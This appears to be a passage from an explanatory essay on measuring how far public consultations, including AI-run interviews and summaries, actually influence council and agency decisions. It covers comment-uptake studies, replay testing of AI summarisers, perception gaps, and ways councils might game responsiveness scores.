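They then agreed on an answer, and a third person settled any remaining doubts. Each comment's score was the share of its requests that matched what the agency did. A comment asking for stricter limits and a later deadline would score 0.5 if the EPA extended only the deadline. Campaign letters were rarely this detailed, so the researchers coded a campaign's general demand for a stricter or looser rule once and compared it with each of the first three points.

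Detailed comments scored 0.42 on average and campaigns 0.26. Fifty-four percent of all comments scored zero. Larger campaigns scored no higher than smaller ones. The EPA mentioned about four-fifths of each kind in its published responses, but it referred to a detailed comment 14 times on average and to a campaign three times.

Detailed comments may have scored higher because of who sent them rather than because of their detail. Regulated businesses and their associations sent 81% of the detailed comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran 68% of the campaigns. Once Balla and colleagues accounted for each comment's length and sender, the gap between campaigns and detailed comments shrank and could have been due to chance. Among campaigns alone, those run by industry scored 0.39, compared with 0.16 for those run by environmental groups and their allies.

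This is surprising, because all the rules date from the Obama administration, which was friendlier to environmental groups. The method may explain part of it, because the scores measure how far the final rule moved from the draft. A group that got most of what it wanted into the draft and then asked for a little more would appear to have failed.

An evaluator can just as easily credit comments with a decision the agency wanted anyway. In 2015 the EPA's head, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on protecting rivers and wetlands. The final rule was in line with the majority's view, but the majority had supported the EPA's own proposal, so the agency could have reached the same result without reading any comments.

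### Tracing comments with language models

These studies were small because people had to read the comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace comments through US rulemaking on a far larger scale. Its dataset covers 2016 to 2026 and contains 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies.

Language models first listed the separate requirements in each draft and final rule, the claims in each comment, and the agency's replies. Other software grouped near-identical comments, so that a form letter sent by thousands of people counted once. A search tool then paired claims with requirements that might be about the same thing, a small model discarded the unlikely pairs, and a language model checked the rest. A language model then judged whether the final rule adopted the comment's wording, adopted its substance in other words, only shared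 its topic, or went against it.

| | Comments on requirements that changed | Comments on newly added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rule took up the wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Rule took up the substance in other words | 11.8% | 32% |

When people checked 51 cases that the model had labelled as direct uptake of wording, they confirmed 80% of them.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect rules, but their percentages leave out comments on requirements that stayed the same, and agencies kept more than six requirements unchanged for each one they modified. The percentages for new requirements may also be too high. The software searches for comments that resemble the new text, so it will tend to find ones that asked for something similar. Some of those commenters may have had the same idea as the agency without influencing it.

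An agency's stated agreement with a comment is a fairly good guide to what the agency did, but a less good guide to why. When agencies said they agreed, the final rule adopted the comment's wording 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when they disagreed. A citation is much weaker evidence that the rule changed. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, described in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), agencies made no change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

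In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) added a comparison group of requirements that nobody commented on. They studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rules that attract many comments may change more throughout, including the parts that nobody mentions.

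Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement didn't seem to affect the EPA's revisions either. The EPA revised 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could also be due to chance. Because a requirement can have both, this is only a rough test of whether the agency followed public opinion.

Commenters addressed 684 of the 12,243 requirements in the drafts. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, they would make up only about 11% of the requirements it revised. Most of the changes apparently had other causes, such as the agency's own second thoughts, a lawsuit or White House review. But the true share is probably higher than the software could detect. More than half of the comments sent to the EPA, including those from many organisations, consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 of these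 attachments.

The study also shows why software should not judge changes by how similar two texts look. Replacing "20 metres" with "15 metres" in a rule leaves almost all of the wording intact but changes where welding equipment can go. Fan and Yao first used a program that compared texts this way. Of 116 heavily discussed requirements that had changed, it classified 58 as lightly edited. They then read all 116 and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the new version. By that standard, only 15 were light edits.

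Studies disagree on what share of requirements survive from the draft to the final rule. Leahey's estimate, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, is one-third. Spangher and colleagues estimate 57%, including requirements that changed. Fan and Yao found that the EPA dropped fewer than 2%. The studies cover different rules and use different methods. If an agency rewrites a sentence, a strict method counts one deletion and one addition, while a looser one counts a revision. A council that wanted to look flexible could choose the method that found the most changes in its plan.

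### Weighting proposals by cost

Uptake can also look high because it counts small and large requests equally. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US federal rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests for clearer wording but a significantly smaller share of the requests to change the policy itself.

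Suppose the bus interviews produce ten proposals. Seven, such as better lighting at bus stops, cost £10,000 each. The other three would each keep one evening service, at £200,000 each. The council adopts the first seven and refuses the other three. It can truthfully announce that it adopted 70% of residents' proposals, although it agreed to spend only £70,000 of the £670,000 they asked for.

Suppose four of the seven adopted proposals were already in the council's maintenance plan. Residents cannot have caused those decisions, so the calculation should exclude those four proposals. That leaves six proposals costing 63 units in total, of which the council adopted three, costing 3 units in total.

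| | Uptake by count | Uptake by cost |
|---|---|---|
| All ten proposals | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| Without the four already planned | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 63 (5%) |

Uptake for the same consultation therefore ranges from 5% to 70%, depending on the measure. A council that published only one of these figures would probably choose the highest. Outsiders can calculate the others if the council publishes the estimated cost of each proposal and a list of what it already planned to do, dated before the first interview.

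Even the 5% is only an estimate of influence. The council might have adopted the last three proposals anyway, for reasons it never wrote down. The interviews might also have changed something that no proposal mentioned. For example, a councillor might hear about the late shifts and ask for a study of night transport.

Cost is also a poor measure of how much a proposal matters. The shared taxi for dialysis patients would cost 2 units and might do more good than an evening service that few people use. Moving a bus by ten minutes might cost nothing and save someone's job. A council could report how many people each proposal would affect and how much, alongside its cost. Some cheap proposals are also politically difficult. In Spain, towns were less likely to carry out proposals that challenged existing policy, even after the researchers allowed for cost.

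The figure measures only how far the decision moved towards what residents asked for. A low figure doesn't prove that the council behaved badly, because spending 60 units on the evening services might have meant closing a day centre.

### Signs that outsiders can check

Residents and journalists usually have no dated list of plans or database of similar decisions, but they can still look for signs that a consultation could have affected the decision.

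| Sign | Encouraging example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Options still open at launch | The council has signed no contract and lists several plans | It may list plans it would never choose |
| Time between closing and decision | The council votes two months after the last interview | The report may have sat unread, while a faster council read interviews as they arrived |
| Named changes | "We kept the 9 p.m. bus because of the dialysis patients" | The council may have planned the change, or made the draft harsher so that it could soften it |
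| Money moved | The final budget has a new line for a taxi | A new grant may have paid for it, and some important changes cost nothing |
| Reasons for each refusal | The council publishes an answer to every main proposal | Someone may have written the answers after the vote |
| Whose proposals succeed | Critics win some changes that officials had opposed | They may win only on minor points, or the council may pick critics it can easily satisfy |

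A very short gap between the close of a consultation and the final policy suggests that public input changed little. Colombia, for example, published its final AI roadmap a few days after its consultation closed, which left little opportunity to rewrite it. A long gap is weaker evidence that input had an effect, because it shows only that the government had time to make changes.

A lack of published reasons can also mislead, because agencies may accept comments without explaining why. None of the Vietnamese ministries in Malesky and Taussig's appendix published a table of responses to comments. Yet drafting committees fully accepted 36% of the 415 comments from the national chamber of commerce.

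US courts long treated an agency's replies to comments as evidence of whether its rule was reasonable. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court instead described replying to significant comments as a procedural duty in its own right. This duty makes replies more likely, but we learn less about an agency from a reply it was required to give.

Researchers need to compare many decisions to see whose proposals tend to succeed. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* covers a random sample of 182 US rulemakings, in which tribal governments and community groups fighting local pollution were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies may favour powerful groups, but a less troubling possible explanation is that they answer only the arguments they are obliged to answer, which would tend to favour businesses even if nobody intended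 it. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' claims were mainly about the law, and agencies have to address both subjects. Individuals raised a much wider range of concerns.

These signs are most useful when they are hard for the council to fake. Thank-you letters are easy to produce, since software can write 4,000 of them. It is harder to fake a note about the dialysis patients dated before the vote, followed by a new budget line for the taxi. An auditor could ask for both, but would still need to check the council's earlier plans in case they already included the taxi.

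### Why counting responses is not enough

All these measures depend on knowing what the public said. This was in serious doubt in the UK's vaping consultation, because the health department attributed about three-quarters of the 118,756 responses to bots. Researchers quoted by Bowthorpe believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

Removing the suspected bots reversed the result. Support for the plans for disposable vapes was 79.6% among the 27,300 or so responses that remained. If every excluded response opposed the plans, support in the raw count would have been about 18%. (This assumes that everyone answered the question on disposable vapes.)

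The result therefore depended on how accurately the department identified bots. On the same assumptions, if about 18% of the excluded responses had come from real people, opponents would have equalled supporters. Nothing suggests that the department made that many mistakes. But a body that wants to keep its plan has a reason to be suspicious of opposing responses, so it should publish how it identified the fake ones and let someone independent check a sample.

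Identical wording is poor evidence that a response is fake. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that a person who borrows a campaign group's words may still be giving their own opinion, and that companies spend heavily on professionals to draft their comments. If officials throw out every form letter, they will discard the views of many real people who are less used to writing to the government. Officials may also miss fake letters, because a language model can easily write 90,000 that all look different.

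Even if every comment were genuine, counting them would not measure responsiveness. The EPA studies found no sign that the number of comments swayed the agency. Larger campaigns did no better than smaller ones, and requirements with opponents were about as likely to change as those with supporters.

Officials can reduce the damage from fake responses by separating what people want from what they know. The council would get a better estimate of how many residents want to keep the evening buses by surveying a random sample than by counting the interviews. It can still read the interviews for facts and arguments it has overlooked, and check any that could change the decision. For example, it can confirm the nurse's point about the eleven dialysis patients by phoning the hospital, even if nobody else mentioned it.

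## Testing AI consultation systems and keeping satisfaction from becoming the target

Phoning the hospital would tell the council whether the nurse is right about the dialysis patients, but not whether the councillors would have heard about them. That is hard to test when officials write the summary, because they can't forget what they have read and start again. The council can rerun an AI tool from scratch as often as it likes, so it can delete the nurse's interview, run the other 3,999 through the same software and compare the two reports.

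### Replay tests

A *replay test* reruns the same responses through an AI system with one known change, to see whether the summary changes accordingly. Computer scientists proposed the general method, *metamorphic testing*, in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that testers often can't say what a program's correct output is but can say how it should change when the input does. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) lists many such rules. For example, adding negative sentences to a text one at a time should make a program rate it as increasingly negative.

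Nobody knows what a perfect summary of 4,000 bus interviews looks like, but some changes to the interviews have predictable effects.

| Change to the interviews | Expected change in the report |
|---|---|
| Delete the nurse's interview | The dialysis patients disappear and little else changes |
| Swap the routes in her condition, so that she would give up route 4 if route 2 kept its 9 p.m. bus | The routes swap in the report too |
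| Replace a set of 700 opponents and 300 supporters of the cuts with 300 opponents and 700 supporters | Majority opposition becomes majority support |
| Remove the 400 people who use route 4 in the evening | Support for its 9 p.m. bus falls from 38% to 32% |
| Reword some interviews without changing any facts | None |

To reverse the majority, testers can draw both sets from the real interviews, so they don't have to invent anyone's opinion. The procedure is otherwise the same for every change:

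1. Someone other than the supplier writes down the change, the expected effect and the pass mark.
2. The testers run the original interviews 20 times, because language models can give different answers to the same input.
3. They make the change, check that they have altered nothing else, and run the new version 20 times.
4. People who don't know which version they are reading record what each report contains.

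A reasonable pass mark for the nurse's interview is that her patients and her condition appear in at least 19 of the 20 reports generated with her interview and in none of the 20 generated without it. If they appear in only 13 of the first 20, the tool has failed, and the single report the councillors receive has roughly a one-in-three chance of omitting them. Even 20 out of 20 would be consistent with a true omission rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Testers should also plant other rare facts, since a tool that includes a hospital may still omit a night school.

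Priest (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* on three AI systems that decide whether people who complain about a financial company should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Priest had a language model change the facts in 200 complaints, for instance by adding a documented bank error. Language models also rewrote complaints in the styles of people who differed in age, location, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to the facts than to the style.

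Two versions of the same complaint written in different styles led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. These differences largely cancelled out across groups, leaving every gap between groups within half a percentage point. An auditor who looked only at averages would have missed them. A council should therefore count how often individual facts go missing as well as check the totals.

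Some of Priest's rewrites also changed more than the style. Two language models that were not being tested compared the rewrites with the originals. One flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. Decisions were still inconsistent among the rewrites that neither model flagged. Terragni's group had a similar problem when it ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but only about 62% of the 937 failures the researchers examined by hand were genuine, so someone needs to read the failures before attributing them to the software.

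A test that checks only whether an AI system can tell support from opposition is too easy. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) had four language models analyse 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock. All four identified support and opposition correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. But they divided the arguments very differently, with one model producing an average of 137 themes and another 237. Some of this is only a difference in vocabulary, but a council that changed suppliers could still get the same figures for support and opposition with a different account of people's reasons.

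When testers remove a group, they also need to test removing the same number of people at random. In the bus case, removing 400 random residents should leave support for the 9 p.m. bus at about 38%. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used random groups in a related test, in which language models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and an automated evaluator scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary covered each opinion. Scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. For randomly chosen groups the difference was at most 0.002, so group size did not explain the shortfall. The evaluator is only a rough guide, because its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings.

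A failed replay test can be more conclusive than a passed one. If the report is the same with and without the nurse's interview, and the councillors read nothing else, her interview cannot have affected their votes. Even if the report changes exactly as it should, the councillors may ignore it. The test also covers only the software's work, so officials who edit the final report could still remove any mention of the patients.

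Testers should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions, as Terragni recommends. A remedy that works on one system may not work on another. Priest's attempted remedy, rewriting every complaint in one plain style, nearly eliminated the gaps between education and status groups in one system but reversed two gaps in another.

### The perception gap

Replay tests examine the summary. To find out whether residents misjudge their influence, researchers have to ask them how much they think they had and compare the answers with their actual influence. MacCoun suggests this sort of comparison between what people believe about a procedure and what it does. The *perception gap* measures the difference as felt influence minus measured influence, on a common scale.

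Suppose the council has 40 members. It gives the summary of the interviews to a random 20 and then asks all 40 for a provisional view on the 9 p.m. bus. Nine of the 20 who read the summary (45%) want to keep the bus, compared with six of the 20 who didn't (30%), so the measured influence is 15 percentage points. Before the vote, researchers ask residents how many more councillors in every 100 support the bus because of the interviews. The average answer is 40, so the perception gap is 40 − 15 = 25 points.

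With so few councillors, the margin of error on the 15 points is about 30 points either way, and the gap could be anywhere from −5 to 55. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take nine times as many councillors, so researchers would have to pool the results of about nine similar consultations. A single council could learn very little from its own figure.

The subtraction makes sense only because both numbers count councillors. Most surveys ask people to rate their influence from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 does not correspond to any particular number of votes. Counting councillors isn't ideal either, because residents care about what happens to the bus. If the interviews raised support to 45% of the whole council, the bus would still lose, even though some councillors had changed their minds. Residents also have to estimate the effect of all 4,000 interviews together, since a single interview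 will seldom have much effect.

Comparing two interviewers avoids most of these problems. Suppose the council randomly assigns residents to a warm interviewer or a blunt one, and asks both groups the same question about the influence of all the interviews. Let F be felt influence and M measured influence. M is the same for both groups, so it cancels out:

(F_warm − M) − (F_blunt − M) = F_warm − F_blunt

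If residents' answers average 46 with the warm interviewer and 34 with the blunt one, the warm interviewer has widened the gap by 12 points, whatever the value of M. A supplier could run this comparison with only a survey before selling the product.

The same design can compare an AI interviewer with a paper form. This is fairer than expecting no gap between perceived and actual influence, because people tend to overestimate their control over events. MacCoun cites a 1988 review by Taylor and Brown, who considered such exaggeration a normal part of healthy thinking. If residents who fill in a form overestimate their influence just as much, the AI interviewer isn't the cause.

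An average perception gap can also hide large errors in opposite directions. If half the residents guess 30 points too high and half guess 30 points too low, the average gap is zero although everyone is wrong. A council can also eliminate the gap by truthfully telling residents that nothing they say will make any difference, which is more honest than misleading them but no more responsive. Because the perception gap measures whether people understand their influence, it should appear next to a measure of how much influence they had.

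### The reporting test

A *reporting test* is easier to arrange than an experiment on council members, which few councils will want. After the vote, the council tells every resident what it decided, and tells a random half exactly what the interviews changed. It then asks everyone how fair the consultation was.

Suppose the council ends all six bus services but pays for the dialysis patients' taxi. Every resident gets a polite letter announcing the end of the services, and half the letters also include these sentences: "The interviews led us to fund a shared taxi for eleven hospital patients. They did not change our decision on any bus service." On a scale of 1 to 7, people who get the shorter letter rate the consultation at 5.0, and people who get the longer one rate it at 4.1. Both groups know the buses are ending, so disappointment about that can't explain the 0.9-point difference. The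 higher ratings seem to have rested partly on a mistaken belief about what the interviews had achieved.

Ratings could also fall because the extra sentences are blunt and some people dislike the tone. The council can check this by sending a third group an equally blunt sentence on another subject, such as the cost of the consultation. Some residents may also have already guessed that the interviews changed nothing, but resent the refusal more when they see it in print. This would be the frustration effect rather than a corrected mistake. To distinguish the two, researchers can ask residents before the letters go out how much they think the interviews changed. If correcting a mistaken belief causes the drop, ratings should fall most among those who thought the interviews had changed a lot.

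Ratings that don't fall are ambiguous too. Residents may have skipped the letter's extra sentences, so the survey should ask them what the interviews changed. If they answer correctly and still rate the consultation at 5.0, they probably valued being heard for its own sake, like some of the students who commented on a goal they knew was final. If residents had more influence than they realised, as with the library that never mentioned its comment cards, the longer letter should raise the ratings.

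MacCoun describes a related approach, which is to tell people how a procedure is connected to its outcome before they take part. Residents then know what their comments can change when they decide whether to spend 45 minutes with an interviewer. A reporting test temporarily withholds that information from half of them, so the council should send that half the longer letter as soon as the survey closes.

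### Safeguards and their weaknesses

These tests will achieve little if the council still renews the contract of whichever supplier has the most satisfied participants. MacCoun cites Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on how con artists persuade a victim to accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw something similar in the complaints departments of shops, and renewing contracts based on satisfaction would reward suppliers for placating participants in the same way.

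The most direct safeguard is to keep satisfaction scores out of training and purchasing targets. A contract can forbid the supplier to train or tune its system on participants' ratings, and require it to disclose which versions it tried and why it chose the one it did. Buyers can compare suppliers by their replay results rather than satisfaction scores. The council should still collect ratings, since a very low score may reveal that the interviewer interrupts people or can't understand their accents.

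Such a rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because approval can enter the training in other forms. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 4,500 sets of ratings of AI summaries and trained an evaluator to predict them. It suggests that others could use this evaluator as a reward model to train AI systems to write summaries that score well. The aim is to represent people better, including minorities. But the raters compared each summary with an opinion they had just written, not with the opinions it summarised, so they were poorly placed to notice what it had left out.

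Outsiders also can't check compliance with terms they never see. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), Open Rights Group says UK public spending on AI covers about 1,500 contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and complains that the systems receive too little scrutiny. It is a campaigning organisation and its statement doesn't mention consultation tools, but publishing the relevant clauses would be an easy way to address part of the complaint.

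The next safeguard is to record, before the first interview, the council's position and which options are still open. Public bodies in the United States often seem to settle the main choices early. In *Developing Regulatory Alternatives through Early Input*, Carrigan and Shapiro (2020) reviewed 25 major federal rules and interviewed current and former officials. They found that agencies usually weigh the alternatives long before publishing a draft, often with outside groups, so public comments rarely contain an option the agency hasn't considered. Most of that early discussion never appears in the published documents, and some of the alternatives that agencies do list are "somewhat unrealistic".

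Carrigan and Shapiro recommend that agencies describe the realistic alternatives, and any early public involvement, in the draft. They also want Congress to consider letting agencies cite this record in court as evidence that they did not act arbitrarily. The second proposal is cleverer because it gives officials a selfish reason to be open. A council could keep a similar record, but it would be reporting its own thinking, and nobody could easily prove that it had left something out, such as a contract it was about to sign.

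After the decision, the council can publish a record that follows each proposal to its outcome. The OECD warns that a lack of feedback and clear accountability may damage people's trust in a consultation's impact. Fan and Yao suggest that US agencies report what happened to each separate requirement in a draft rule, rather than just summarising the main issues. For the buses, part of the record might look like this:

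| Proposal | Raised by | Already planned? | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 9 p.m. bus on route 4 | 1,520 residents | No | Refused: £90,000 a year |
| Get the dialysis patients home | 1 resident | No | Shared taxi, £20,000: hospital confirmed the need |
| Better lighting at one bus stop | 210 residents | Yes, in the maintenance plan | Adopted, but not because of the interviews |

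The third column matters most, and a council that wants credit will be tempted to omit it. A long record can also serve the council more than the residents. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports Love's argument that US agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide policy. If so, stronger legal duties to respond may produce longer records without more policy changes.

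These measurements are more believable if an outsider makes them. Fan and Yao worked entirely from outside the agency, using published drafts, comments and final rules. They also checked their own software by hand and reported where it failed. An outsider could do the same for the bus consultation only if the council shared the interviews, with names removed, and let the outsider run the AI tool.

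Independence also depends on who pays the auditor, since one chosen by the council will want to be chosen again. A national audit body could instead audit a few consultations, chosen at random after they end. This would keep the cost down, and no council would know in advance whether its consultation would be audited. Councils would have to keep their interviews and software settings long enough for an audit.

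If a council can adopt only two of these safeguards, the dated record and an independent replay test are probably the best choices. The record takes a few hours of an official's time, and nobody can create an honest one afterwards. The replay test needs no cooperation from councillors, and the supplier can't pass it by making a good impression.

### Gaming a responsiveness score

Responsiveness scores are proxies too, so a council under pressure to raise them may do so without becoming more responsive. The simplest way is to propose bad options that it plans to withdraw later. *When Will They Listen?* raises the possibility that US agencies "over-propose", publishing a harsher rule than they want so that they can soften it when people object.

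Suppose the council wants to end six evening services. It announces that it will end eight, then keeps two after residents object. It can now say that residents saved a quarter of the threatened services, although the interviews changed nothing. A pre-launch record won't expose this if the council lies in it too.

Documents written for other purposes may expose planted options. If each service costs £200,000 a year and the council's budget assumed savings of £1.2 million, it was planning to end six services, not eight. The draft contract with the bus company and the drivers' rosters may show the same thing. Auditors can also look for a pattern over many consultations. If a council reverses a quarter of its proposed cuts whether residents are furious or indifferent, it is probably deciding on its concessions in advance. Planting options can also hurt the council, because the two extra services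 will make more people angry, and a few of them may remember at the next election.

A council can also choose to concede only what it doesn't mind losing. The agencies in *When Will They Listen?* were most willing to clarify their wording, and accepted only 14% of comments that challenged a rule's legal basis. Many of those legal objections may have been wrong, and clearer wording is often worth having, so this pattern doesn't prove gaming. Weighting proposals by cost reduces the credit for small concessions. But officials could then overstate the cost of what they grant, so costs should be estimated before the vote.

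Another way to raise a score is to split one change into several entries. A council that moves a bus stop could record the new location, a new timetable and better wheelchair access as three separate changes. An auditor can deal with this by asking of each entry what Fan and Yao asked of each rule, which is whether anyone would have to behave differently as a result. The auditor can also count changes that only make sense together as a single change.

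A high target would do harm even if nobody cheated. It would give the council a reason to drop a good plan because a few hundred people disliked it, or to adopt a bad proposal to improve its figures. Auditors should therefore use the scores to decide which consultations to examine, and councils shouldn't have to reach a set level.
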